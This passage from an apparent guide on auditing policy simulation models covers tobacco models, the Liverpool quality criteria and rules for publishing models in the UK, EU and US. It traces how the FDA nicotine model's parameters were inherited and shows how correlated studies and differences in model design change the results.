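In *Tobacco Control Policy Simulation Models*, a protocol for a review of tobacco models, Huang, Head and colleagues (2021) argued that not all existing quality checklists suited the field. For example, the 2013 version of CHEERS was for economic evaluations, and GRADE mainly rates how certain the evidence is. The Liverpool team therefore wrote its own criteria. For *Identifying best modelling practices for tobacco control policy simulations*, Huang, Head and colleagues (2022) searched five databases for peer-reviewed studies up to 2019, added papers from an earlier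 review, and found 146 eligible papers and 25 distinct models.

The reported paper counts for the 25 models add up to only 88. The other 58 papers presumably describe models that appeared in only one paper, since the team extracted data only for models used in two or more. SimSmoke, a compartmental model, was used most often, in 18 papers.

A model earned one point for each of the nine criteria it met. The last column gives the nearest count from the review, which does not always match the criterion exactly.

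| Criterion | A model earns the point if | Among the 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Population | its data represent the people the policy covers | 21 used registry or administrative data |
| Policy effectiveness | the effect of the policy comes from empirical evidence | 5 relied on experts' or the team's assumptions |
| Smoking status | it captures cumulative smoking (intensity, history, age at quitting) | 6 simulated smoking or quitting histories |
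| Diseases | it covers most important smoking-related diseases, both illness and death | 17 modelled diseases at all |
| Lag time | it includes the delay between smoking and disease | 11 reported one |
| Transparency | technical or non-technical documents are available | 19 had documentation |
| Uncertainty | the team ran and reported uncertainty or sensitivity analysis | all reported some sensitivity analysis; 11 reported uncertainty in results |
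| Validation | the team validated it | 13 mentioned a check beyond peer review |
| Equity | it explores effects on inequality | 4 did |

None of the 25 models came with source code or even pseudo-code (a plain outline of what the program does), so anyone wanting to rebuild one had to work from prose and tables. Only four models reported effects on inequality, which is few given that smoking is concentrated among poorer people.

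The review ends in 2019, so it can't show whether modellers have since become more open. It covers only English-language journal articles, not government reports, where models used in impact assessments usually appear. Its figures therefore describe academic practice better than official practice. A second reviewer checked half of the data extraction forms.

### What the nine-point score rewards

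Suppose the team has published a description of the town model. The model earns one point for population because it simulates the town itself, one for documentation, and one for sensitivity analysis because we tried a different quit rate. It fails the other six, so it scores three out of nine, with or without the programming error.

Suppose the team adds heavy and light smokers, a set of diseases with illness and death rates, and a delay before each disease, and guesses all the new numbers. The score doubles to six. The guesses don't lower it, since the evidence criterion concerns only the effect of the policy. Huang and colleagues concede that their framework may encourage complexity, but argue that richer models make better use of the available data. That defense is fair for a model that counts deaths, but harder to accept for Tobacco Town, an agent-based model in the review that simulates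 where people buy cigarettes and what they pay. Tobacco Town loses the point for diseases even though its question doesn't involve any.

The points are also unweighted, which the paper acknowledges "risks being simplistic". The FDA's nicotine model would lose one point for taking its policy effect from specialists, the same as for ignoring inequality, even though the specialists' estimates determine most of the result. It is hard to see how the FDA could have earned the point for its policy effect, since the policy had no precedent.

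The uncertainty and transparency criteria are weaker than their names suggest. All the models were reported with some sensitivity analysis, so they all meet the uncertainty criterion as worded, although fewer than half had a range on their results. A model can earn the transparency point even if its code is not released. The highest scorer, a New Zealand model called BODE³, got eight points out of nine without released code. The team may have left out a criterion on code because it chose only criteria that at least one existing model already met, and no model would have met that one. None of the nine criteria covers funding, although the team recorded it and found five studies with tobacco industry money.

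The review's abstract links high scores to higher citation rates, but its results compare scores with the number of papers published using each model. The review suggests that two models may account for much of the pattern. Even a strong link would show only that high scores and frequent use are correlated.

The energy department weights the scores in its log, which has 30 checks in five groups (documentation, structure and clarity, verification, validation, and data and assumptions). A business-critical model should reach 90%, and other models 85%. Weighting helps, but a model can score 90% and still have a serious fault. The guidance describes passing an audit as mostly a matter of showing "that the right processes have been followed". The nine separate answers from the Liverpool criteria are more useful than their sum to an auditor who has to inform a decision.

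### Official duties to publish models

Under the 2025 Aqua Book, UK departments "should" publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, or explain why they haven't. The list gives each model's name, its use and links to anything published. But departments "may choose" whether to release the model itself, with its code, data and assumptions.

A department can also leave a model off the list if its director of analysis agrees and someone documents the reason internally. Acceptable reasons include national security, commercial interests and "policy under development". The last is awkward for impact assessments, because outsiders most need to see a model while the policy can still change. HM Treasury also allows departments to omit a model if people might change their behaviour when they learn about it. Because the reasons are internal, someone who finds a gap in the list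 can't tell which one applies, or whether the department forgot to include the model. The National Audit Office found gaps in 2022, which is a reason to check.

The European Commission keeps a public, searchable online inventory of its models called MIDAS. Entries describe a model's purpose, ownership, structure, inputs and outputs, and the impact assessments that used it. The Commission's Better Regulation Toolbox, its manual for officials who write impact assessments, has a chapter on simulation models, and the annex on methods in an impact assessment describes the models used. This makes it easier than in the UK to trace a model from one policy to the next. But a MIDAS entry need not include the model's code.

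### The US order on "Gold Standard Science"

On paper, the United States requires the most disclosure. President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, requires agency heads to publish the data and models behind information likely to have "a clear and substantial effect" on important public policies or private decisions, including source code where applicable. They must do so only "to the extent practicable" and subject to other laws and protections for national security, personal privacy and confidential business information. Agencies can also withhold the risk models they use to choose enforcement targets.

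The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its exemption 5 allows agencies to withhold internal documents such as drafts and advice. The order also bars staff from using that exemption to withhold these models unless the agency head authorises it in writing, after notifying the White House science office.

The order also requires agency staff to document uncertainty, including how it spreads through a model, and to mention the important assumptions whenever they publicise a result. The FDA's nicotine analysis might need more work to comply, because its range was calculated with death rates and baseline trends held fixed. Agencies must also review regulations and scientific evaluations from 20 January 2021 to 20 January 2025 for consistency with the order, and the nicotine proposal came out four days before that period ended.

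One of the order's rules affects a model's inputs as well as its outputs. Agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. The order's examples are a climate scenario with very high coal use and a pessimistic projection of the North Atlantic right whale population that a federal appeals court rejected. Both made the case for stricter regulation look stronger. Cautious assumptions can also make that case look weaker, as when the FDA left out any lives saved in the first three years of the nicotine limit. It is less clear whether officials would call that assumption overly precautionary.

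Much of the criticism is about who enforces the order. Each agency's head designates a "senior appointee", either a presidential appointee or a non-career senior official, to oversee how alleged violations are handled. That person can have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline, and may consult scientific experts but doesn't have to. The order allows no other process for judging violations unless the law requires one. It also creates no right that an outsider could enforce in court, so a researcher whose request for a model's code is refused cannot sue under the order itself.

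Thousands of people signed an open letter against President Trump's "gold standard science" order (Tollefson and Garisto, 2025, *Trump's call for 'gold standard science' prompts outcry*). The Office of Rep. Tonko's *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science* objects that political staff could "correct" findings they disliked. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, replied that people appointed to represent the public have a responsibility to help direct research that taxpayers fund (Daniel, 2025, *'Gold Standard Science' Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts*). His reply defends political oversight of research in general, but the critics' narrower worry is that an appointee could change a result.

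According to FYI, a science policy news service, *Science* editor-in-chief Holden Thorp thought it logical to worry about misuse, but also blamed scientists' defensiveness about criticism for making the order possible.

Daniel found that agencies' first plans under the order mostly continued or expanded existing policies on integrity and public access. Maryam Zaringhalam of the Center for Open Science, who worked in the White House science office under President Biden, said the administration was not meeting its own standard. She cited an Energy Department report playing down the harm from greenhouse gases, which she said had not gone through regular peer review.

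By 2026 the main complaint was selective use. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration promised 'gold standard science.' Scientists say they got fool's gold* (2026) quotes Daniel Jernigan, who had resigned from a senior post at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He said the administration accepted weaker evidence for the harms of vaccines than for their benefits. In one case, the agency's acting director delayed the release of a study finding that COVID-19 vaccines cut hospital admissions by 55%, reportedly because he wanted a randomised trial instead. White House spokesman Kush Desai answered that the administration was keeping political agendas out of policymaking, and called scientists who had kept quiet during the pandemic "either delusional or partisan hacks". The reply the newspaper printed did not address the vaccine study.

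These complaints give an auditor reason to check which models an agency has and has not published. None of them is about the duty to publish models and code, which would help an auditor whoever is in office.

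## Tracing where a model and its numbers came from

A well-documented model has a source for every parameter, but the source is often the report of an earlier model, whose number came from somewhere else. A number can pass through several respectable papers without anyone asking whether it suits the new question, so the auditor has to trace it back to its origin. This tracing produces the model's lineage, the record of the earlier models, data and estimates that went into it.

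### Drawing the lineage

An auditor can most easily start from a single claim, such as the FDA's estimate that a nicotine limit would avoid 4.3 million tobacco deaths by 2100. That claim depends on a program, a model structure, a set of parameters and the estimates of seven specialists. Each has its own history, since a team can keep an old structure and replace all its numbers, or keep the numbers and rewrite the program. For each one, the auditor finds out who made it, what question it was made to answer, which years its data cover, and what has changed since. The tracing ends at an observation, such as a survey answer or a death certificate, or at someone's judgement.

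The auditor draws a diagram with a box for every dataset, model and expert panel, and arrows showing what later work took from each. It helps to label each arrow "copied", "updated" or "re-estimated", and to date each box by the years its data describe, not the year of publication. The auditor then adds arrows to the studies that use the model's results, because those studies will need correcting if the results turn out to be wrong.

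Tracing a single parameter to its source can take several steps. In the FDA model, 13.2% of 17-year-old boys who use no tobacco take up noncombusted products alone each year. The FDA calculated this figure because it found too little data on people starting regular use. It multiplied the rate at which boys of that age start smoking, 4.08% a year, by 3.23. The multiplier is the ratio of boys aged 9 to 17 who used only noncombusted products (4.58%) to those who smoked (1.42%) in school surveys between 2017 and 2020. The 4.08% comes from a statistical model that researchers fitted to interviews from 1965 to 2018 and projected forward to 2021.

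Tracing the 13.2% to its source reveals two limitations. The multiplier compares current users, not new ones, so it is accurate only if both habits last equally long. If teenagers give up vaping sooner than smoking, it understates how many start vaping. The vaping rate also depends on the smoking rate, so a smoking rate a tenth too high would make the vaping rate a tenth too high. The agency did run a sensitivity analysis with rates from a study that followed e-cigarette users directly.

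### CISNET and the survey behind the numbers

The smoking rates come from the Cancer Intervention and Surveillance Modeling Network (CISNET), a consortium sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. Its lung cancer group used the National Health Interview Survey to reconstruct the smoking history of each US birth cohort (people born in the same year or period). The group's members build different kinds of models, all of which can use these histories as inputs. They also publish the rates on the consortium's website for others to use.

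Shared inputs make models easier to compare, because any difference between two results must then come from the models, not the data. But a fault in the shared histories affects every model, so agreement between the models will not reveal it.

Work outside the consortium also uses the survey. According to CISNET's registry entry *SimSmoke (Georgetown)*, that model takes its rates of starting and quitting from the same survey. In the FDA model, the survey supplies adults' initial tobacco use, the CISNET rates, the smoking habits of new immigrants, the death rates of people over 35 who never smoked, and the extra risk of death from smoking. The official smoking figures that the agency used to check its projections also come from the survey. If some smokers tell interviewers that they don't smoke, the error will affect the inputs and the check in the same direction.

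### From an invented product to a nicotine limit

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories and the FDA built the original model, which is not the agent-based model that the Institute of Medicine examined. They built it to answer a different question, namely what would happen if a less harmful tobacco product came on the market (Vugrin, Rostron and colleagues, 2015, *Modeling the Potential Effects of New Tobacco Products and Policies*). They made up the product and its parameters to demonstrate the model, and warned readers not to treat the results as forecasts. They also noted that the approach would suit policies that lead people to switch products.

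Apelberg and colleagues applied the model to a nicotine limit in *Potential Public Health Effects of Reducing Nicotine Levels in Cigarettes* (2018), using estimates that eight specialists gave in 2015. The FDA updated that version in its 2023 document.

| Part | 2015 model | 2023 model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Nine use states, one-year steps | The same | Inherited |
| Starting population | US in 2000 | US in 2021 | Updated |
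| End of projection | 2050 | 2100 | Extended |
| Rates of starting and quitting smoking | CISNET, late 1990s, held constant | CISNET, survey data to 2018, held constant | Data updated, constancy inherited |
| Relapse | Zero | Zero | Inherited |
| Risk of death from smoking | Survey participants of 1997–2004, followed to 2006 | Participants of 1997–2018, followed to 2019 | Updated |
| Risk from the other product | Invented: a quarter of the extra risk from cigarettes | Smokeless-tobacco users, from 1982 | Replaced |
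| Risk for people who use both | The higher of the two risks | The same | Inherited |
| Change in behaviour | Invented | Specialists' estimates from 2018 | Replaced |

The inherited rows need as much of an auditor's attention as the updated rows, which are easier to notice because the agency describes them as changes. Holding smoking rates constant was a reasonable simplification in a demonstration, but the model now does so over eight decades to support a $30.6 trillion benefit. The FDA concedes that the CISNET rates may not fully reflect recent falls in smoking among young people. It tested a lower rate of starting and a higher rate of quitting in separate sensitivity analyses.

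The headline results moved in opposite directions between versions. According to Cancer Today, the 2018 paper projected that 5 million smokers would quit within a year and 8.5 million deaths would be prevented by 2100. The 2023 medians are 12.9 million and 4.3 million. The number of deaths prevented probably fell partly because fewer Americans smoke now, which leaves fewer deaths to avoid. But the agency changed the starting year, the death risks and the specialists' estimates together, so readers can't tell from the headline results how much each change contributed. Someone with the code could find out by making the updates one at a time.

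The specialists' estimates can be traced too. For the 2018 round, the FDA's contractor invited the same eight people back, and seven accepted. It told them not to look at their 2015 answers, but in the opening workshop they discussed the Apelberg paper, whose projections came from those answers. They had therefore seen what their earlier views implied before they gave new ones. The median estimate of how many smokers would quit in the first year rose from 25% to 36%, and the median cut in the rate of starting to smoke rose from 46% to 63%. The FDA thinks the panel had changed its mind about the appeal of e-cigarettes and had new trials to consider, which is plausible. But the 2018 round can't confirm the 2015 one, because it is a revision by mostly the same people.

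Some of the model's test results also predate its current parameters. The FDA compared the 2015 version's smoking projections with official figures for 2000 to 2012, and the 2018 version's projections with those for 2015 to 2022. These comparisons support the model's structure, which hasn't changed, but they are weaker evidence for the 2023 parameters, which neither version used.

The FDA estimated the drop in deaths from second-hand smoke, fires, cigars and pipes by multiplying the model's estimated drop in cigarette deaths by ratios of past deaths. If the cigarette figure is 20% too high, the other estimates will also be 20% too high. The benefits table in the impact analysis lists them separately, which makes them look more independent than they are.

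### How common reuse is

Model reuse means using an existing model, or its inputs or outputs, in a later study or for another question. Feirman and colleagues (2016), in *Mathematical Modeling in Tobacco Control Research*, searched five databases in July 2013 for studies that projected a tobacco-related outcome. They found 263 studies, of which 118 (45%) used one of 18 models.

In the later set of papers that Huang and colleagues collected, SimSmoke accounted for 18 and BODE³ for 11, together a third of the 88 papers they counted by model. SimSmoke had already been adapted for many countries by 2015. Vugrin and colleagues listed versions for 14 individual countries, from Albania to Vietnam.

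Reuse also happens when a new study borrows only some numbers, which is harder to spot because the model has a different name. *The Public Health Gains Had Cigarette Companies Chosen to Sell Very Low Nicotine Cigarettes* estimates what a nicotine limit would have achieved in 1965, 1975 or 1985, using a CISNET model and experts' estimates of how smokers would respond. A later simulation of a nicotine limit's effect on smokers with depression also relied entirely on expert elicitation, according to Psychiatric News' *Capping Nicotine Levels in Cigarettes Would Benefit Smokers With Depression*. An auditor who wanted to cite these studies in support of the FDA's result would first have to check whether their estimates came from the FDA's panel, because if they did, the studies would add little support.

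### What reuse saves and what it costs

The most obvious reason to reuse an existing model is that a department can spend its time on the new policy rather than on rebuilding the simulation of births, deaths and ageing. Huang and colleagues suggest that the large number of independently developed tobacco models may be unnecessary duplication. There has also been more time to find errors in an older model. Several teams may have found its bugs, and its builders may have been able to compare early projections with what happened. When one model covers many countries or policies, readers can also compare the results without wondering whether a difference comes from the modelling.

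Copying a model also copies its faults. If three neighbouring towns of the same size copied the town model with its programming error, each would get the same wrong answer of 50 fewer smokers, and a council might find the match reassuring.

Parameters can also become outdated, and their age is easy to miss when a newer paper cites them. The 1982 study behind the FDA's e-cigarette risk estimate is an extreme case.

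A model may also be used to answer a question it was not built for. SimSmoke was built to predict the effects of tobacco control policies. *Scoping of Policy Impacts for Regulating E-cigarettes (SPIRE)*, a survey of UK evidence, describes a study that used it to estimate how vaping affected smoking in Britain, although the model did not include vaping. The researchers used earlier data to project smoking after 2012, took the projection as what would have happened without vaping, and attributed the difference between it and survey results to vaping. The method is ingenious, but it attributes to vaping any error in the projection and the effects of anything else the model missed. Such an error would hardly matter in a comparison of two policies in the same model, because it would affect both, but here it becomes part of the estimate.

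Reusing a model seems worthwhile for a department with little time, provided that it rechecks the inherited parts for the new question. However, reuse is a poor way to find out whether a result is right.

### Counting independent estimates

When many studies agree, it is tempting to treat each as a separate piece of evidence. A formula shows how much this can overstate the case. If *n* estimates have the same variance, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation *r*, the average of all *n* is only as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

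*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one estimate has variance σ², the average of *n* independent estimates has variance σ²/*n*. If the errors of each pair of estimates have correlation *r*, they cancel less, and the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting this equal to σ²/*m* and solving for *m* gives the formula.

If 18 teams model the town and all take the baseline quit rate from the same survey, their estimates will be correlated, because the survey's sampling error shifts them all in the same way. Suppose this shared error has a standard deviation of about 6 smokers, and each team's own choices add a separate error with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation is the shared part of the variance, 36 ÷ (36 + 9) = 0.8. The 18 studies then count as 18 ÷ (1 + 17 × 0.8) = 18 ÷ 14.6, or about 1.2 independent ones.

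Averaging all 18 answers lowers the standard deviation from 6.7 smokers to 6.0. An analyst who assumed the teams were independent would report 1.6. Adding more teams would hardly help, because with a correlation of *r* = 0.8 between teams, the effective number of independent teams can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

| Correlation *r* | 2 studies | 5 studies | 11 studies | 18 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
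| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Two independent studies are worth slightly more than 18 studies with a correlation of 0.5 between them. A department that can pay for one more study should therefore choose one with different data and different builders.

The 0.8 is only an illustration and does not apply directly to the 18 SimSmoke papers, because they do not all estimate the same quantity. Real correlations also differ from pair to pair and cannot be read off a list of citations. The lineage does allow a rough guess at *r*, which is high if the studies share the inputs that cause most of the uncertainty and low if they share only minor ones.

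### The Aqua Book's rules for reused and multi-use models

Reused work can need fresh checks, and the HM Treasury guidance also calls for controlled changes and regular review for any analysis that stays in use. If a team only reruns a model with new inputs, the checks should focus on whether the team used the right version, data and parameters.

The guidance also covers "surrogate data", which describe something related to the quantity of interest and are used in its place, like the smokeless-tobacco risk in the FDA model. The analyst should explore how much the substitution affects the result, reconsider using the surrogate if the effect is large, and record the decision so that the assurer can check it.

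A multi-use model is one that several users or groups rely on for related but different purposes. HM Treasury suggests a steering group chaired by the head of the developing team, with senior members from each main user group. If the builders divide the model into modules, with different analysts and assurers for each, they have to check the modules both separately and together. They can do this with, for example, a test suite, which is a set of standard runs repeated after every change to see whether the whole model still behaves as expected. According to the guidance, multi-use models carry a greater risk of use outside their intended scope, so the analyst must tell every user clearly what the model is for and what its limits are.

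These rules are sensible, but the steering group is optional, and its chair leads the team whose work it oversees. None of the multi-use rules requires the owner to list who used each version, though the owner would need that list to warn people about an error. The rules also suit a department's own model better than an academic one, which can spread through publications without any steering group.

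### A lineage table to fill in

The auditor can fill in the last column from the model's documentation and interviews with its builders, using a separate row for each parameter that matters to the result. "Unknown" is a legitimate entry and belongs in the audit's findings.

| Part | What to record | Example: the FDA nicotine model | Model under audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Language, version, authors, changes since the last tested version | MATLAB; first version by Sandia and FDA researchers | |
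| Structure | First use, original question, what later teams added or removed | 2015, for an invented low-risk product; same nine states | |
| Parameter | Original data, years and people they describe, every calculation since | Boys of 17 taking up noncombusted products: smoking interviews 1965–2018, projected to 2021, times a ratio from school surveys | |
| Expert estimates | Who gave them, when, for what question, what they had read | Seven specialists, 2018, for a limit of 0.4 mg/g; had discussed the 2018 projections | |
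| Tests | Version tested, comparison data, whether those data also fed the model | Smoking levels: 2015 and 2018 versions, against the survey that supplies many inputs | |
| Shared inputs | Other models that use the same data or experts | SimSmoke uses the same national survey | |
| Later uses | Who uses the results, from which version, whom to tell about an error | FDA economists, for the benefits in the impact analysis | |

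## Comparing models that are built differently

Two teams can model the same rule with carefully chosen inputs and publish estimates of its effect that differ several-fold, without either having made a mistake. Usually they made different choices about what the model should contain or count. An auditor can use the lineage to see which parts the two models share, and then needs to find out which of the remaining parts cause the difference.

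### Choices that move the result

The baseline scenario can affect the estimate more than anything the rule does. Suppose a second team modelling the town of 200 smokers expects 8% of them to quit each year without the rule, instead of 5%, perhaps because e-cigarettes are spreading. The baseline scenario then ends with 131.8 smokers after five years instead of 154.8. Both teams still expect 118.1 smokers under the rule, so the estimated effect falls by nearly two-thirds, from 36.7 fewer smokers to 13.7.

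The FDA saw a milder version of this when it reran its nicotine model as if a menthol ban had taken effect in 2025, two years before the nicotine limit. The ban would already have led some smokers to quit, so the limit had a smaller effect. Deaths avoided by 2100 fell from 4.3 million to 3.4 million, and life-years gained (the extra years people live) from 76.4 million to 60.6 million, about a fifth in each case.

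The time step usually matters less. If a programmer simulates the town in monthly steps and divides the yearly quit rates by 12, the effect is 34.6 instead of 36.7. A yearly rate of 10% then removes only 9.6% of smokers over the year, because each step applies to a slightly smaller group. Converting the rates properly closes the gap. A model with no time steps is a bigger problem, because it compares two end states and can't show when the benefit occurs.

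Models also differ in which diseases they include. *Estimating the Population Health Impact of Recently Introduced Modified Risk Tobacco Products* (Lee, Abrams and colleagues, 2020) reports that Philip Morris International's model counts deaths from lung cancer, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart disease and stroke, which make up about two-thirds of deaths from smoking. A model that counts smoking deaths from every cause would report about 50% more, even if the models were otherwise the same.

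The lag between quitting and lower risk affects when deaths decline. Lee and colleagues estimate that a quitter takes about 30 years to lose 90% of the extra risk of lung cancer or COPD. If the extra risk shrinks by a constant proportion each year, it halves roughly every nine years, and someone who quit five years ago still carries 68% of it. A model without a lag removes all of it on the day the person quits, so it overestimates the deaths the rule prevents in the early decades.

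Discounting can shrink health totals as well as money totals. The FDA does not discount its total of 76.4 million life-years, although about three-quarters of them fall after 2060. Discounted to 2025 at 3% a year, the total would be roughly 21 million. Comparing the FDA's total with another model's discounted total would therefore show a large difference even if the two models agreed.

### When rankings survive and when they don't

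Singh, Wilson and Blakely (2020), in *Simulating future public health benefits of tobacco control interventions*, checked how common such differences are. They searched the Medline database for models of tobacco policies that projected health effects and covered at least two of cancer, cardiovascular disease and respiratory disease. Of 1,911 papers, 186 qualified, and the team extracted details of the 13 models that had appeared in three or more of them. SimSmoke accounted for 46 papers. (Huang and colleagues, using a different search, counted 18.)

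Five of the 13 models did not include a future trend in smoking without the policy, and nine did not include one in disease. Seven had no lag between quitting smoking and the fall in risk. One had no time steps, and two estimated only deaths averted, so these models could not be compared with the others on years of life. Singh and colleagues concluded that results from different models are often not comparable, but that one model's ranking of several policies may still hold. A fault such as a missing disease affects the estimate for every policy in the model, so it may not change their order.

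They also point out that this fails when policies act on different age groups, because those policies depend on different parts of the baseline. An example is comparing a "tobacco-free generation" law, which bans sales to anyone born after a certain date, with a programme that helps adults quit.

The town can show the reversal if ten people there now start smoking each year. Since 5% of the 200 smokers quit each year, the number stays at 200. One policy raises the quit rate to 7%, and the other halves the number of people who start. The table gives each policy's reduction in smokers after 20 years, first if, without any policy, ten people a year would have kept starting, and then if that number would have dropped to four.

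| Policy | Ten start each year | Four start each year |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the quit rate from 5% to 7% | 43.8 fewer smokers | 32.4 fewer smokers |
| Halve the number who start | 64.2 fewer smokers | 25.7 fewer smokers |

The policy for teenagers comes out well ahead if teenage smoking stays constant, but the policy for adults does better if teenage smoking was about to fall anyway. A model that holds constant the rate at which teenagers start smoking would always rank the teenage policy first, and its output would not show that the ranking depended on that assumption. Leaving out the lag between quitting and the fall in risk biases the ranking the other way, because the model then treats adults who quit as safe at once and overstates the benefit of the policy for adults.

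Singh and colleagues are not neutral about how models should be built. Singh's co-authors Wilson and Blakely led the development of BODE³, the New Zealand model that Huang and colleagues scored highest, and Singh has used it. This doesn't affect their counts much, but it is relevant to their recommendation that modellers standardise.

### Ten models of new tobacco products

Lee and colleagues compare models of what happens when a less harmful tobacco product comes on the market. They knew of 13 such models by mid-2018, six funded by tobacco companies and seven publicly funded. All six industry-funded models and four of the publicly funded ones take a broadly similar approach, though their builders made different choices within it. These ten models follow a population with and without the new product, simulate changes in people's tobacco use, and then calculate deaths.

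| Model | People followed | Groups by tobacco use | Extra risk from the new product (smoking = 100%) | Extra risk from using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altria, first model | One cohort from age 13 | 7 | 9% | 100% |
| Altria, second model | All ages | 9 | 5% | 100% |
| British American Tobacco | All ages, UK | 7 | 5% | 100% |
| Japan Tobacco International | Adults | 5 | 4–10% | Sum of the two, allowing for 42% fewer cigarettes |
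| Philip Morris International | Ages 10–79 | 5 | 20% | 60% in many runs |
| Reynolds American | One cohort from age 12 | 9 | 8% | 100% |
| FDA, early version | All ages | 9 | 25% | 100% |
| Levy, first model | One cohort from age 15 | 5 | 5% | 70% |
| Levy, second model | Ages 15–99 | 5 | 5% | No dual use |
| University of Michigan | Adults | 3 | 0%, or 10% in a sensitivity analysis | 100% |

The fourth column matters most for product switching. If *F* is the extra risk from the new product, with smoking as 1, a smoker who switches completely reduces their risk by 1 − *F*, and a person who would never have used tobacco but takes up the product increases theirs by *F*. If everyone involved is the same age, one switcher offsets (1 − *F*)/*F* new users. That is 19 new users at 5%, about seven at the 12% in the FDA's 2023 document, and three at 25%. Models that agree on how many people switch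 and how many start could therefore give a regulator opposite answers about whether teenage uptake cancels out the benefit to smokers, if they use different values of *F*.

Funding does not explain the risk assumptions in this column well. Philip Morris International assumed one of the highest risks, and the two publicly funded Levy models assumed the same 5% as two of the industry models. Nearly all ten studies concluded that a new product would probably improve public health. The early FDA modelers were more cautious and warned that more people starting could offset the gain over time. Much of the agreement follows from the low risk most teams assumed, so it is weak evidence that the assumption is right.

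Two of the other three models, both publicly funded, projected harm. One, by Soneji and colleagues, projected that e-cigarette use in 2014 would lead 2,070 more adults to quit but 168,000 more young people to start smoking, with a loss of 1.51 million years of life. Those figures are based on the assumption that e-cigarettes are 95% less harmful than cigarettes. If they are assumed to be 50% less harmful, the loss rises only to 1.60 million, so the result depends little on the product's own risk and mainly on an estimate that young people who try e-cigarettes have 3.5 times the odds of taking up smoking.

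Lee and colleagues think that estimate may be far too high, because teenagers who try e-cigarettes might have smoked anyway. They add that smoking in the US and UK fell faster in 2014–2016 than earlier trends predicted, whereas a strong gateway effect should have slowed the fall. This objection is reasonable, though an overall fall could still hide a smaller gateway effect. The comparison narrows the dispute to whether these teenagers would have smoked anyway, which researchers can study directly.

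Many of the paper's authors work for tobacco companies, and several built models that the paper compares. No one who published the Soneji model is an author. The authors decline to name a best model, partly because nobody can formally validate any of the models. The paper's tables of assumptions are more useful to an auditor than its conclusion about the direction of the effect.

Lee and colleagues also suggest reporting the proportion of smoking deaths avoided rather than the number. If one team thinks smoking is twice as deadly as another team does, its count of deaths avoided is twice as high, but the proportion is about the same. The proportion still differs when teams disagree about behaviour. In the town, the rule cuts smoking by 24% with the 5% baseline and by 10% with the 8% baseline.

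### Two models of the same nicotine limit

In a comment urging the FDA to adopt the nicotine limit, CAsToR (2025) described its own projections as consistent with the agency's. Its main projection comes from a microsimulation that its researchers first reported in a preprint, *Health, Equity, and Economic Impacts of a Nicotine Product Standard*. CAsToR's results and the FDA's agree closely on one measure but differ by a factor of 2.5 on the other.

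| | FDA | CAsToR microsimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is simulated | Groups by age, sex and tobacco use | Individuals, with or without major depression |
| Main survey | National Health Interview Survey | National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 2005–2023 |
| Response to the limit | FDA's expert elicitation | FDA's expert elicitation |
| Period | Limit from 2027, results to 2100 | Limit from 2027, results to 2100 |
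| Name of the death count | Tobacco-attributable deaths avoided | Premature deaths averted |
| Deaths | 4.3 million (1.6 to 4.6) | 1.7 million (1.3 to 1.7) |
| Life-years gained | 76.4 million | 74.7 million |
| Life-years per death | 18 | 44 |

The best clue is in the last row, which is simple division. If each averted death gave one smoker 44 more years, the people the limit saved would typically have died in their forties. Few smokers die that young, so the CAsToR count probably leaves out many people who gained years of life.

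The FDA calculates deaths avoided and life-years gained differently. For deaths, it compares each year's deaths among tobacco users with the number expected if they had the death rates of people who never used tobacco. It calls the excess "attributable" deaths and adds up the yearly reductions in that excess under the policy. For life-years, it counts everyone alive in each year of the policy scenario, subtracts everyone alive in the baseline scenario, and adds up the differences.

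Suppose a woman would have died of smoking in 2050 at age 65, but under the limit she quits and dies in 2065 at 80. By the FDA's method, the limit has avoided roughly one tobacco death and gained 15 life-years. A team that compared total deaths up to 2100 in each scenario would find the same 15 life-years but no death averted, because she dies in both. That method counts a death as averted only if the person is still alive when the projection ends.

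The FDA's published figures allow a rough check. Its cumulative life-years gained rise from 47.4 million in 2080 to 76.4 million in 2100, an average of 1.45 million a year. A life-year is one person alive for one year, so the policy scenario has on average about 1.45 million more people alive in those years. If births and migration are the same in both scenarios, that is also how many fewer people have died, from any cause. Counted this way, the FDA's model would show about 1.5 million deaths averted by 2100, close to CAsToR's 1.7 million and closer to the 1.6 million in the journal version of the CAsToR study (Skolnick, Brouwer and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of Reducing Nicotine in Cigarettes on Mortality, Economic Costs*).

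So the most likely explanation is that the two teams counted deaths differently and their models largely agree. This is an inference, because CAsToR's comment doesn't define "premature". The word could also mean deaths before a fixed age, which would raise the years per death too. CAsToR's team could settle this by reporting both counts from the same runs.

The difference affects how people should read the FDA's headline figure of 4.3 million prevented deaths. *Implementing a nicotine cap to make America Healthy Again*, a 2026 commentary by Carroll, Hatsukami and colleagues that urges the government to finish the rule, compares this to sparing a population larger than Oklahoma's. But in the FDA's projection, the country never has close to 4.3 million extra people, because the limit postpones most of those deaths, by 18 years on average, and many of the people it helps still die before 2100.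 This is a large benefit, but it differs from the one the comparison suggests.

The close match in life-years is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both teams took the most important input, the response to the limit, from the FDA's expert elicitation. The FDA's own figure also changed by 21% when the agency changed the baseline, much more than the 2% gap between the two teams' figures.

A second CAsToR model shows the opposite pattern. It projects 1.2 to 2.3 million premature deaths averted, a range that includes the microsimulation's 1.7 million, but only 19.1 to 39.5 million life-years, about a quarter to a half of the microsimulation's total. A reader who compared only deaths would think the two CAsToR models agree.

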